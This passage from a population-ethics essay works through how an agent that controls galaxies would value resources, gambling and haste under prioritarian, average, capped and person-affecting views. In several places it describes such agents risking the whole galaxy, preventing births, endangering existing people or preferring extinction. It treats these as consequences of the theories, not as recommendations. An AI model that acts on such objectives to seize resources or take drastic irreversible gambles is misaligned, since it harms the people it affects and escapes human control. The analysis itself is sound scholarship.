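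A prioritarian agent uses resources in the same way as a total-view agent that measures welfare differently. Someone who thought that a life with *r* units had a welfare of √ln *r*, and added up welfare, would make all the same choices. The argument for priority therefore depends on a prior idea of what counts as an equal gain in welfare. Some prioritarians have tried to define equal gains using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale that economists derive from preferences between gambles. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that the intuition about helping the worse off does not support a view built on that scale.

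### A sharper Repugnant Conclusion

The prioritarian view shares the total view's Repugnant Conclusion, and under it a huge population of lives barely worth living can be better even with less total welfare. Holtug calls this the super-repugnant conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100. On the total view, matching them takes 100 trillion people at a welfare of 0.01. With the square root, it takes only one trillion, who together have a hundredth of the original 10 billion's total welfare.

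The problem also arises with lives that are well worth living. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, expects many prioritarians to agree that raising two people from 1 to 20 is better than raising one person from 20 to 100. Adding 20 billion people at 1 to a population of 10 billion at 100 seems to make things no worse, as in the mere addition paradox. Everyone is then moved to 20. For each original member who loses 80, two newcomers gain 19 each, which is an improvement by the prioritarians' judgement. The result is 30 billion people at 20, with 600 billion units of welfare, down from the original 1,000 billion. Francis finds it hard to believe that this is no worse than the starting point.

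An egalitarian could object to the first step because adding the newcomers creates inequality. Prioritarians who think only absolute levels matter can't make this objection. They could adopt a critical level, so that adding people at 1 makes things worse, but Francis shows that the argument also works with better lives. For example, a person at 1,001 is joined by another at 100, and then both move to 500, which leaves the total one unit lower than at the start. If the critical level is above 100, the example just needs larger numbers.

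Parfit responded by restricting the priority view to cases in which the same people exist in every outcome, so other principles would have to cover the rest. He compared this to trusting an ethical theory about finite amounts of happiness even if nobody can extend it to infinite amounts. Francis replies that the total view can be extended to different numbers of people without this particular problem, so the problem still counts against the priority view. The restricted view would also be of little use to an agent that controls galaxies, since nearly everything it could do with them would affect who exists.

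Holtug nevertheless thinks the prioritarian view is more plausible than the total view, partly because of how it treats bad lives. Creating one person at −10 and another at 10 makes no difference to the world's value on the total view, but makes the world worse on the prioritarian view, because welfare below zero has more weight. Holtug adds that this weakens the case for population growth, since some new lives will go badly and a crowded, impoverished world would probably be violent. This is a serious consideration on Earth, but it would do less to restrain an agent that could ensure a decent life for everyone it created. If the agent couldn't, and every galaxy would have the same mixture of good and bad lives, it would want either every galaxy or none.

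Some critics take these problems as a reason to give up priority altogether. Huemer (2012) argues in *Against Equality and Priority* that a benefit to a worse-off person adds no more value than an equal benefit to a better-off one. One of his premises is that an outcome is better if it has more total welfare, a higher average and no greater inequality. An agent persuaded by this would create fewer people and give them better lives, but if it moved to the total view, it would still want as many galaxies.

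### What a life at zero is worth

All these results assume that *f*(0) = 0, so that a life at the neutral level adds nothing, but the case for priority doesn't require this. Adding a constant to *f* changes no ranking when the population is fixed, because it changes every outcome's score by the same amount. If the population can vary, each new life adds the constant to the score, so the constant determines which new lives count as gains.

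The function that favoured the city, −1/*w*, is negative for every positive level of welfare. An agent that maximised its sum would count even a very happy new life as a loss, and would create nobody. Adding 1 gives 1 − 1/*w*, which ranks Nagel's options in the same way but is positive whenever welfare is above 1, so an agent that used it would want the whole accessible universe. Someone who tested the two agents only on choices where the same people exist either way would see no difference between them.

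Taking the logarithm of welfare is another common way to give priority to the worse off, and it has a similar problem. Since ln 1 is zero, a new life counts as a gain only if its welfare is above 1. Nobody chose that cut-off for a moral reason, and it depends on the unit of welfare. If the unit is made half as large, everyone's number doubles and the cut-off falls to half the welfare it was before.

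Adler's formula makes the choice explicit by scoring each life as *f*(*w*) − *f*(*l*), where *l* is the welfare level at which a new life adds nothing. Setting *l* at zero gives the version in the model, and a higher *l* gives a critical-level version. But *l* must still be chosen, and it can't be zero if *f* is −1/*w* or the logarithm, because both fall without limit as welfare approaches zero. Brown (2007) concludes in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the simplest form of the view is untenable when populations vary, and proposes revised forms.

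### Versions that want less

Some forms of the prioritarian view do make the agent want less of the universe. One divides the weighted sum by the number of people. In the model, the agent would then give everything to a single life, and the Milky Way would provide about 82 per cent of the attainable value. But the value of adding a person would then depend on how well off everyone else is, which is hard to reconcile with Parfit's point about altitude.

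Another prioritarian view is person-affecting and gives priority only within a fixed group. If the group has 10 billion people, the Milky Way alone would give each person 100 billion units, enough to provide about 72 per cent of the value possible with the model's whole accessible universe.

Holtug considers a compromise that gives priority among people who exist in both outcomes and applies the total view to anyone who exists in only one. It leads the agent in circles. Suppose the priority score is ten times the square root of welfare, and there are three options:

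- A: Pat has 16 and Quinn has 1.
- B: Pat and Quinn have 8 each.
- C: Pat has 8, and Rae exists in Quinn's place with 8.

B beats A, by about 57 to 50. B and C are equally good. But A beats C, because Pat's extra welfare adds about 12 and replacing Rae with Quinn subtracts only 7. An agent might pay to move from A to B, switch to C, and then pay again to return to A.

Sufficiency views give priority only to people below a threshold. The philosopher Roger Crisp sets it at the point where compassion ends, since few people feel sorry for the rich for having less than the super-rich. Holtug doubts that concern stops at any threshold. If half a population would live for 300 years and the other half for 100, it seems better for everyone to live for 200, even if 100 years is already enough. The standard formula also gives people below the threshold absolute priority, so the smallest loss to one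 of them outweighs any gain to any number of people above it.

Suppose the threshold is a welfare of 4.6, which takes 100 units of resources per person. Ten billion existing people could reach it with the resources of 100 stars. On the standard formula, welfare above the threshold still breaks ties, so the agent would take more galaxies if doing so harmed nobody below the threshold. If welfare above the threshold doesn't count at all, the agent has no use for more galaxies.

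Even that limit disappears if new lives count as gains until they reach the threshold. Tarsney and Thomas class sufficiency views as a special case of prioritarianism, and an agent that held one could keep adding lives like any other prioritarian. In the model, the threshold would make no difference, because the agent would stop enriching each life long before its welfare reached 4.6. To keep the limit, the score would have to count only shortfalls, with zero for anyone at or above the threshold. The agent would then be satisfied with its 100 stars, but it would see no loss if the people living there were the last who ever existed.

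## The average view: few minds, unless the rest of the universe counts

An agent that follows the average view has no reason to create another person who would be exactly as well off as everyone else, so it lacks the reason that total-view and prioritarian agents have to fill every new galaxy with people. How much of the universe it wants then depends on whose lives the average includes. If the average includes only lives the agent can affect, the Milky Way provides about two thirds of the attainable value in the model. If it also includes animals that died long ago and any life in unreachable galaxies, the Milky Way might provide 2 per cent, or almost nothing.

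### The case for averaging

People use averages to compare how well societies are doing. India's total income is far larger than Denmark's, but people don't conclude from this that Indians live better than Danes. The average view applies the same standard to whole worlds. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because an enormous population of lives barely worth living has very low average welfare.

The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper reason. He imagined someone choosing between societies, knowing they would have an equal chance of being anyone in the one they chose. Their expected welfare in each society would equal its average welfare, so if they wanted the highest expected welfare, they would choose the society with the highest average.

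The argument works well when every society has the same number of people. When the numbers differ, it assumes that the chooser is certain to exist. Suppose there are 1,000 possible people, and the choice is between a society of 100 people at welfare 10 and one of 200 at welfare 8. Someone who is certain to exist expects 10 in the smaller society and 8 in the larger. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, with nonexistence counting as zero, expects 1 in the smaller society and 1.6 in the larger, and so would choose the larger, which also has the higher total.

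Tarsney and Thomas remark that philosophers often discuss the average view but rarely endorse it. One reason is how it treats misery. If the only person alive has a welfare of −100, pushing that person down to −101 and creating a crowd of people at −99 would raise the average. Pressman, who defends the view in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), starts by observing that nearly every theory of population ethics has implications that are hard to accept. The observation is fair, but it supports the average view only if the alternatives are worse.

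### One mind with all the resources

If *n* lives share *R* units equally, average welfare is ln(*R*/*n*), which falls with every extra life, so the best number of lives is one. A single mind that had the resources of the whole Milky Way would have a welfare of ln 10²¹, or 48.4, and with those of the accessible universe it would have 72.1. The Milky Way would provide 67 per cent of the attainable value, and one star would provide 32 per cent. In an early draft of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas mentioned a similar future, in which the population is one individual who spans a galaxy.

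The agent doesn't care how many minds there are, but it still wants more resources. Each doubling of its stock adds 0.69 units to the mind's welfare, so it would take every galaxy it could get without giving anything up. It wouldn't give up much for the later ones, though, since the last of the 20 billion galaxies would add only about one 20-billionth of a unit. If it already had the Milky Way, it would bet it on a chance of doubling only if the chance of winning were at least 98.6 per cent. Its haste is also low, at about one part in 360 billion a year.

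An agent with the average view that controlled the Milky Way would risk the whole galaxy to gain the entire accessible universe if the chance of success were above 67 per cent. If it controlled only one star, it would accept any chance above 32 per cent. Losing would leave nobody alive, so this agent is not cautious by ordinary standards. These results assume that one mind's welfare can keep rising at such a scale, which is far from obvious.

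### Who stays in the average

A world with one mind is a disturbing goal for an agent that starts with 10 billion people. Critics have long objected that the average view favours killing people whose welfare is below average. Hurka (1982) showed in *Average Utilitarianisms* that whether it does depends on how one takes the average.

In his example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, but one man enjoys only 900. Suppose we average happiness across the people alive at each moment, then add up those averages. The man lowers the average at every future moment, so on this view it would be better if he died, even though he is very happy. A timeless average instead adds up the happiness within each life and averages over all the lives ever lived. Killing the man would lower this average, because his life would still be counted but would contain less happiness. Tarsney and Thomas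 consider the timeless version the most plausible, and their results are about it.

The timeless average also has a serious flaw. Suppose that every life so far has contained 100,000 units of happiness, but a change in the climate will reduce this to 90,000 for future lives. Each new child would lower the average, so on this view it would be best if humanity died out, even though the children would have wonderful lives. Taking the average at each moment and adding these up over time avoids this problem, because an empty future adds nothing to the sum. But that method favours a vastly longer history of barely positive happiness over a shorter, superb one. An agent that followed it would also want a lot of resources, because it would have the same reason to stretch its fuel over more years, if it can, that a total-view agent has to spread resources over more lives.

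Hurka also asks why anyone should average welfare across people but add it across times, when the two problems have the same form. Averaging across both would be consistent, but it would imply that a man who has enjoyed 1,000 units of welfare a year, and can expect 900 a year from now on, should die to keep his lifetime average from falling.

In the timeless version of the model, ten billion living people stay in the average whatever the agent does, and giving each of them an equal share is best. If nobody else counts, the Milky Way then provides about 52 per cent of the attainable value. The agent would still have a reason to prevent further births, because every child would need a share. The 67 per cent figure applies only if the agent starts with an empty world or does not count existing people.

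### How an unaffected population changes the result

A timeless average includes the dead, and this overturns most of the picture so far. Suppose the background population has *Z* individuals with an average welfare of *z*. The agent adds *n* lives, each with a welfare of *w*. Total welfare is then *Zz* + *nw*, shared among *Z* + *n* individuals, so the average rises by

*n*(*w* − *z*) / (*Z* + *n*).

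If *n* is much smaller than *Z*, the denominator is close to *Z* whatever the agent does. The agent can then influence only *n*(*w* − *z*), which is the score on a critical-level view with a critical level of *z*. Each new life above the background average adds about as much as the one before, so the agent again has a reason to add more lives.

Tarsney and Thomas proved that this holds in general. As the background population grows, the average view comes to rank an agent's options in the same order as a critical-level view, and the relative sizes of the differences between options also converge. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney gave the example of a background population of 10¹⁰⁰ individuals at welfare zero. An agent choosing between two much smaller groups will then raise the average most by picking the group with more total welfare.

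The background can be much smaller than that. The earlier choice was between raising 10 billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating newcomers at 1.5. If we count nobody else, the average view favours raising the existing people however many newcomers there could be, because adding newcomers always leaves the average below 1.5. But about 100 billion humans have lived so far. If their average welfare was zero, creating 100 billion newcomers would give an overall average of 0.76, while raising the existing people would give only 0.18. Tarsney and Thomas's formula implies that a background of about 4.3 billion is enough to guarantee agreement with the critical-level view in this case.

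Many philosophers count this dependence against the average view. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981. Parfit gave the best-known version when he argued that whether to have a child should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

### How many lives are out of reach

The Egyptians are a tiny part of the background if animals have welfare. Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of past animals from deliberately low figures. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive today. If there were always that many, and a tenth of them died each year, then 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. A similar calculation for all vertebrates, most of them fish, gives 5 × 10²⁰, assuming 10¹³ were alive at a time over 500 million years.

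A mouse might count for less than a person. But if each mammal counts for a fiftieth of a human, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests for mice, the mammals together still count for as much as about 10¹⁶ humans. Weighting each mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons lowers the total to about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas also note the ethical objection that such weights conflict with giving everyone's welfare equal consideration.

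Life elsewhere could make all these figures trivial. The universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part accessible from Earth, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it should be beyond our reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this population than about the past animals, because nobody has found alien life.

The average welfare of the background is even harder to estimate than its size. Most wild animals die young, so Tarsney and Thomas think that if animals make up most of the background, its average welfare is plausibly near zero and may be slightly negative. If advanced civilisations make up most of it, the average could be almost anything.

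### The exchange rate between present and future

Tarsney and Thomas then apply these numbers to a choice between the welfare of people alive now and the survival of a large future population. They assume 10 billion people now have a welfare of 1. If humanity avoids a catastrophe, another 10¹⁷ people, roughly the number Earth could support over the next billion years at present population levels, will live with a welfare of 2. They also assume that the background population has an average welfare of zero and that the chance of catastrophe is one half.

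Their exchange rate is how much average welfare the present generation should be willing to lose for each unit of reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The last column shows a simplified formula's prediction.

| View | Background population | Exchange rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1.9999996 | 2 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 4,001 | 4,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1.999 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |
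| Critical-level | Any | 2 × 10⁷ | None needed |

Suppose a policy would reduce the welfare of everyone alive by 2 per cent. With no background population, the average view supports it only if it lowers the risk by at least one percentage point. With a background population of 10¹³, a reduction of one in 200,000 is enough, and with 10²⁰, about one in a billion.

Without a background, the size of the future population hardly matters. With a background of 10¹³, far larger than the present generation of 10 billion but far smaller than the future one, the exchange rate grows with the size of the background. The average view gives weight to every additional future life, as the critical-level view does, only when the background is also larger than the future population. A background much larger than the present generation may therefore still be too small to have this effect in a choice about galaxies.

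### Adding the background to the model

In the model, the agent chooses how many lives to create alongside *Z* unaffected individuals. Take *z* as zero, and let *x* be the average welfare across everyone. As on the total view, a new life adds its own welfare, *w*, and reduces the combined welfare of the agent's other lives by 1. It therefore raises the average only if *w* − 1 is more than *x*, and the agent should stop adding lives when the two are equal.

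Each life then has a welfare of 1 + *x*, which takes *e*^(1+*x*) units of resources. The average itself is *x* = *n*(1 + *x*)/(*Z* + *n*), which simplifies to *x* = *n*/*Z*. Since *n* is *R*/*e*^(1+*x*), the attainable value is the solution of

*x* *e*^*x* = *R* / (*eZ*).

The table gives the result for several background populations. The last column is the minimum chance of winning at which an agent that controls the Milky Way would bet all of it to double its resources.

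| Background population | Value with Milky Way | Value with accessible universe | Milky Way's share | Chance of winning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 72.1 | 67% | 98.6% |
| 10¹³ (past mammals, weighted) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 39% | 96% |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ (past mammals) | 4.8 | 26.8 | 18% | 89% |
| 5 × 10²⁰ (past vertebrates) | 0.46 | 20.4 | 2% | 65% |
| 10³³ (hypothetical aliens) | Almost 0 | 0.007 | One 20-billionth | 50% |

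While its resources are small compared with the background, the agent adds lives much as a total-view agent would, and value grows almost in proportion to resources. Once the new lives outnumber the background, they dominate the average. Adding more then mostly reduces the weight of each new life, so the agent does better by enriching them, and value grows roughly with the logarithm of resources. If the background is past vertebrates, an agent with the Milky Way's resources is near the point where it switches from adding lives to enriching them. It would support about 2 × 10²⁰ people, each with only 4.3 units. With the accessible universe, it would support about 10²² people, each with 2 billion units. It would reach half of the attainable value with about 370,000 galaxies, so it would be far more easily satisfied than a total-view agent.

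The average view matches the total view throughout only if the background is much larger than 2 × 10³¹, the number of subsistence lives that the accessible universe could support. A larger background increases haste as well as appetite. Haste rises from one part in 360 billion a year with no background to one part in 107 billion with the past vertebrates, and one part in 5 billion with 10³³ aliens.

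Uncertainty about the number of aliens pulls the agent back towards the smaller estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that 10³³ aliens exist and a 1 per cent chance that the background contains only past vertebrates. If the aliens exist, the agent can raise the average by no more than 0.007. If they don't, it can raise the average by 20.4, and a 1 per cent chance of that gain adds about 0.2 to the expected average. An agent that maximises the expected average will therefore plan for a nearly empty universe, although it thinks the universe is almost certainly full. The Milky Way's share stays at about 2 per cent. Tarsney and Thomas's argument that expected averages match expected critical-level scores applies when the agent is certain that the background is large enough, and this example shows why that condition matters.

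If the background's average welfare, *z*, is positive, it works like a positive critical level, as if the agent had fewer resources. If *z* is sufficiently negative, the agent does best by creating people whose lives are worse than nothing. For example, if a very large background has an average of −2, the agent does best by creating as many people as it can at a welfare of −1, because they raise the average.

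This weakens the case for averaging, since one of its main attractions was avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. If a large background population has an average welfare of zero, a version of that conclusion returns. If the average is positive, the agent can prefer adding people who suffer to adding people with good lives, as it would with a positive critical level. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as hard to accept as the ones that averaging was meant to avoid. Their results also imply that outsiders could manipulate the agent. A distant civilisation that held the total view could create vast numbers of simple creatures with welfare near zero and send proof of it, and the agent would then start maximising total welfare, as that civilisation wanted.

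### Leaving out what the agent cannot affect

A defender of averaging could respond by counting only the agent's causal future, the part of the universe that its actions can still influence. This would exclude past animals and unreachable aliens. The response works as far as resources are concerned, because without that background population the Milky Way's share returns to between 52 and 67 per cent, depending on whether people alive now are still counted in the average.

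Tarsney and Thomas reply that some of the background lies in the future. Most human choices barely change how many wild animals will live over the next century or how well they will live, so these animals alone provide a background of about 10¹⁴ vertebrates. In the model, a background of that size would lower the Milky Way's share to about 36 per cent. The reply is stronger for a charity choosing between projects than for an agent capable of settling galaxies, which could presumably change the lives of all those animals.

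Their other objections are harder to answer. Someone who wants to make the world better has an obvious reason to raise its average welfare. It is much less clear why they should care about raising the average only in the part that lies in their future, if doing so makes the whole world worse.

The restriction can also put an agent in conflict with its successor. Suppose the agent must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before the next decision, or one person at −1, who will live after it. Its successor has the same values and will create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the agent creates the person at 0, the successor ignores that life because it has ended, and creates the one person at 6. If the agent creates the person at −1, the successor counts that life and creates the three people at 5, because the average is then 3.5 rather than 2.5.

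By the agent's own count, average welfare is 3 in the first of these histories and 3.5 in the second, so the agent creates the person who suffers. Both it and its successor would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5. A single agent choosing at two different times could also end up with a history it likes less, although it might avoid this by sticking to a plan made in advance.

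A further danger arises if the restriction excludes past happiness as well as past people. Hurka notes that some averages that include only future happiness favour killing people below the average, because an early death removes them from the count. This restriction would reduce the agent's demand for galaxies but again endanger people who are already alive.

The philosopher Kalle Grill tried to stop the welfare of ancient Egyptians from affecting whether people should have children today by averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues argue that the same problem then arises within a generation. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the welfare of Egyptians born in the same period, across an ocean that nobody had crossed. Parents today might have to avoid years in which many cicadas hatch. Under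 relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which births in distant galaxies happen at the same time, so the value of a widely spread civilisation could depend on how fast an observer was moving.

Grill's method can also give a higher score to an outcome in which everyone is worse off. Suppose three people would have welfare of 11, 21 and 31, and the two best off are born in the earlier of two periods. The averages for the two periods are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the middle person is instead born in the later period and everyone loses one unit of welfare, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. An agent with this objective would want very few people in each generation but as many generations as possible.

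### Variable-value views

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise in which extra people matter a great deal when the population is small and hardly at all when it is large. Variable-value views do this by multiplying average welfare *w* by a quantity that rises with population size *n* but levels off. One simple choice is *n*/(*K* + *n*), where *K* sets how quickly the quantity levels off. The score is then *nw*/(*K* + *n*), the same as on the average view with *K* background individuals at welfare zero.

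The earlier table therefore also describes an isolated agent with this objective. The Milky Way provides about 48 per cent of the attainable value if *K* is 10 billion, but 2 per cent if *K* is 5 × 10²⁰. An agent with a variable-value objective can therefore want almost any amount of the universe, depending on the *K* its designer chooses.

A real background population counts towards the size at which population size stops mattering. Tarsney and Thomas show that, if the background is large enough, variable-value views approach the same critical-level view as the average view does. They can't say in general how large it must be, because the quantity that depends on population size can keep rising almost in proportion to it up to any size.

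Views that adjust for inequality usually behave similarly. If the score is average welfare minus a penalty for inequality, a large background population makes it approach a prioritarian sum. One exception ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them. With a large enough background population, adding one excellent life slightly below the best in the background can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. Tarsney and Thomas call this crazy. If the background includes unknown aliens, an agent's decision about whether to settle a galaxy would depend on the welfare of the happiest aliens.

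### Caps on value

Large backgrounds also make one kind of cap on value ineffective. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish a cap on the value of the whole universe from a cap on the difference humanity makes to that value.

If the cap applies to the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast amount of value elsewhere, even filling the accessible region would move the total only a short way along the curve. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose, for example, that the rest of the universe contains 150 times the welfare the agent could create, and that this has brought value halfway to the cap. On a simple curve (total welfare divided by itself plus a constant), half of the accessible universe would give the agent 50.1 per cent of the gain from all of it. Its appetite for resources would be practically the same as on the total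 view. The cap would restrain the agent only if a gamble offered prizes far larger than the accessible universe, or if the universe turned out to be nearly empty.

A low cap on the difference the agent makes does create a satiable goal. For example, the cap could be set so that the common-sense utopia described earlier, which stays within one solar system, provides half the maximum value. If value follows the curve *s*/(*s* + 1), where *s* is the number of stars used this way, the Milky Way would provide all but one part in 100 billion of the maximum.

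Such a cap can lead an agent to refuse obvious improvements. For example, suppose the universe is equally likely to have a value of 0 or 10 if the agent does nothing. By acting, the agent would make the value 11 where it would have been 0, and 1 where it would have been 10. Acting is plainly better, because it gives an even chance of 1 or 11 instead of 0 or 10. But if the agent counts gains only up to 5, it sees an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 9, and does nothing.

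How much of the universe the agent wants also depends on how it combines good and bad outcomes under the cap. It could subtract the bad from the good and cap what is left. Adding one pleasant solar system could then take a future from worthless to halfway perfect, even if that future contained a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere. If the agent capped gains but not losses, a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a near-perfect one, and the agent might prefer extinction.

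Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to apply the curve to good and bad separately. Expansion can then do harm even when almost everything goes well. If a civilisation fills 10²² stars and one part in 10²² goes wrong, one star's worth of bad results, which is enough to cancel half the maximum value. At that failure rate, an agent that uses the curve above for both good and bad does best with 10¹¹ stars, about the number in the Milky Way in the model. If one part in a million went wrong, it would do best with only 1,000 stars.

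## Person-affecting views: a fixed number of claimants

An agent that serves a fixed group of people gets little from distant galaxies, because extra resources can only make the same people richer. If the group is everyone alive today, the Milky Way provides about half of the attainable value in the model. The agent still has to hurry far more than one with the total view, because the people it serves are dying. Both results depend on who belongs to the group, which varies between versions of the view.

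### The case for the view

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone. A child who is never conceived misses nothing, so nobody has a complaint if a galaxy stays empty. Narveson wrote that "morality has to do with how we treat whatever people there are", and that preferring more people or fewer is a matter of taste. The total view implies that a couple has some moral reason to have a happy child, though almost anything may outweigh it. Greaves notes that many people deny there is any such reason.

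This idea is hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose the newcomers to a settlement could have a welfare of either 6 or 60. If adding them at either level leaves the world as good as before, the two outcomes must be equally good. But adding them at 60 is better, because the same people would have much better lives. The philosopher John Broome used an argument of this kind to show that adding a person can't always leave the world's value unchanged. A common response is to specify which people count and add up only their welfare.

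### Who counts

Presentists count the 8.2 billion people alive now. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever the agent does. People will be born next century in any case, but who they are depends on the exact moment of conception, which tiny disturbances change. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that almost any action on Earth will soon alter the identities of everyone born afterwards. For a decision as large as whether to settle the galaxy, the necessitarian group is therefore barely larger than the presentist one. The philosopher Michael Plant concluded that people with this view should focus on long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens or ants.

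The necessitarian group also depends on which options are available. Suppose an agent can choose between these two:

- A: Sam and Tess each have 10.
- B: Sam has 11 and Tess has 1.

Suppose a view counts only the people who will exist whichever option the agent chooses. In option A, Sam and Tess each have a welfare of 10. In option B, Sam has 11 and Tess has 1. Both people exist either way, so A is better, by 20 to 12. Now add a third option in which Sam has 5 and Tess is never born. Only Sam exists under all three options, so only Sam counts, and B becomes better than A, by 11 to 10. The third option reverses the ranking of A and B even though it is the worst of the three for Sam. A more powerful agent has more options, so fewer unborn people will exist under all of them. If the agent could prevent every future birth, no unborn person would count.

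Actualists count everyone who will in fact exist, so how many people count depends on what the agent does. If the agent fills a galaxy with people who have good lives, filling it was an improvement because those people now count. If it leaves the galaxy empty, that was no worse, since those people never exist. The agent can therefore justify either choice afterwards, and actualism doesn't determine how many resources it should want.

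Harm-based views assess an outcome by how far each person falls short of the best the agent could have done for them. An agent that controls a galaxy could have given any newcomer far more than an equal share, so each newcomer adds to the harm, however good their life is. The agent would share its resources among existing people as a presentist agent would, but it would also have a reason to prevent births. On views where different populations can't be compared, almost none of the agent's options could be ranked, because almost any use of a galaxy changes who exists.

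Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create a life of unrelieved pain. An agent with this asymmetric view would count the bad lives in a new settlement and ignore the good ones. It would rather leave the galaxy unsettled unless it could guarantee that nobody there would have a life worse than nothing.

### The non-identity problem

Parfit describes a woman who could have a healthier child by postponing her pregnancy. If only effects on particular people matter, she seems to have no reason to wait, because the healthier child would be a different person. This is the non-identity problem. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers have long considered it the most serious objection to these views. A growing number accept the implication that it is permissible to create someone with a barely good life instead of someone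 else with a wonderful one. Others have developed wide person-affecting views that avoid this implication. Roughly, these views give us a reason to create the better-off person if we are going to create one of two people, but no reason to create an additional person.

An agent that settles space faces this problem in almost every decision. Suppose it will found a colony of a billion people and can give each of them either 1.1 units of resources, for a welfare of 0.1, or 10 units, for a welfare of 2.3. Different people will be born under the two plans. On a narrow view, neither plan is better for the colonists, so the agent should choose the poorer colony and keep the difference for people alive now.

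On a wide view, the agent has a reason to choose the richer colony. It needs enough resources for everyone it expects to exist, but it still has no reason to found the colony. A narrow view limits the agent's demand for resources only by treating a future barely worth living in as no worse than a splendid one.

### Working the model

If *N* people share the stock equally, *V(R)* = *N* ln(*R*/*N*). For 8.2 billion people, the Milky Way provides each person with about 1.2 × 10¹¹ units, the resources of 12 stars, which gives a welfare of 25.5. The accessible universe provides each person with 2.4 galaxies, which gives a welfare of 49.2. The Milky Way therefore provides about 52 per cent of the attainable value, and two fifths of its stars would be enough to provide half of the attainable value.

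An agent that controlled the Milky Way would refuse an even gamble between doubling its resources and losing them all. A win would raise each person's welfare by 0.69, while a loss would reduce it from 25.5 to zero, so the agent would need at least a 97.4 per cent chance of winning to accept. But it would risk the galaxy and everyone's life for the whole accessible universe if the chance of winning were slightly better than 52 per cent.

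The table shows what happens as the group grows, using Tarsney and Thomas's figures for living vertebrates and for the people Earth could support over the next billion years. The last column refers to the same bet on doubling.

| Who counts | Number | Units each from the Milky Way | Milky Way's share of value | Chance of winning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 52% | 97% |
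| Vertebrates alive now | 10¹³ | 10⁸ | 44% | 96% |
| People on Earth over the next billion years | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 28% | 93% |
| A hypothetical larger group | 10²⁰ | 10 | 9% | 77% |
| A still larger group | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 | 3% | 50% |

These figures are crude because they treat a fish like a human and assume that a billion years of people must share one stock. But they show that the group can grow much larger before the Milky Way is no longer enough. Making the group a thousand times larger reduces the Milky Way's share by only about eight percentage points.

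If the Milky Way provided less than two units for each claimant, a person-affecting agent would gamble on doubling its resources at worse than even odds, which a total-view agent would refuse. The person-affecting agent has a fixed number of claimants, so it can't respond to a shortage by creating fewer people, as a total-view agent can, and may take desperate risks to provide for them.

### Aliens and divided minds

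*Person-affecting views may be dominated* describes two ways in which the necessitarian group could be vast, even without Earth's future generations. The first involves distant aliens. We can't affect them until light from Earth arrives, so everyone alive there then will exist whatever we choose now. After billions of years, light from Earth might be reaching hundreds of billions of new stars each century. If some of their inhabitants have very long lives, a necessitarian agent has a reason to reach them.

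A civilization acting on a person-affecting view would have to reach distant inhabitants quickly, because light from Earth would start to change who was born there. If we ignore the expansion of space, a ship travelling a billion light years at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive 10 million years after that light. Unless the inhabitants lived that long, nobody whose existence was independent of our choices would be left to help. Messages sent at the speed of light could reach them sooner, but nobody knows whether there is anyone to receive them.

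The second possibility comes from a thought experiment about fission, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies. Both patients who wake up seem to be continuations of the original person. Some philosophers say there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation. Others say the original person has died. Copying a mind that runs on a computer would raise the same issue.

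If every copy counts as one of the original people, an agent that serves those people can increase the number of claimants without limit. In the model, it would do best with about 9 × 10²⁰ copies of each living person, each with 2.72 units. It would then want as much of the universe as it would on the total view. If fission is death, the extra minds are new people, so copying adds no claimants and the agent wants no more than before.

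A necessitarian could reply that an extra copy exists only if the agent makes it, so it isn't someone who will exist regardless of what the agent does. *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, either way, these views must accept fission versions of the problems they were supposed to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Someone who told an agent to serve everyone alive today, but didn't specify how to treat copies, would leave largely undetermined how much of the universe the agent would try to use.

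### Deaths and haste

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the world's population. If an agent's goal is to provide for the people alive today, each year of delay removes that share of its claimants. Each survivor can then receive more of the same resources, which offsets a little of the loss, so the attainable value in the model falls by about 0.74 per cent a year.

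This agent loses only one part in 246 billion a year to the shrinking of the accessible universe, so nearly all of its reason to hurry comes from deaths. That reason is about 37 million times as strong as a total-view agent's, because a total-view agent can use the resources meant for someone who has died to support someone else. To raise its chance of success by 1 per cent, a person-affecting agent would wait about 16 months, while a total-view agent would wait 50 million years.

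Bostrom argued in 2003 that if nobody alive today will survive long enough to use the resources of space, extinction matters on a person-affecting view because each person alive today would lose about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first.

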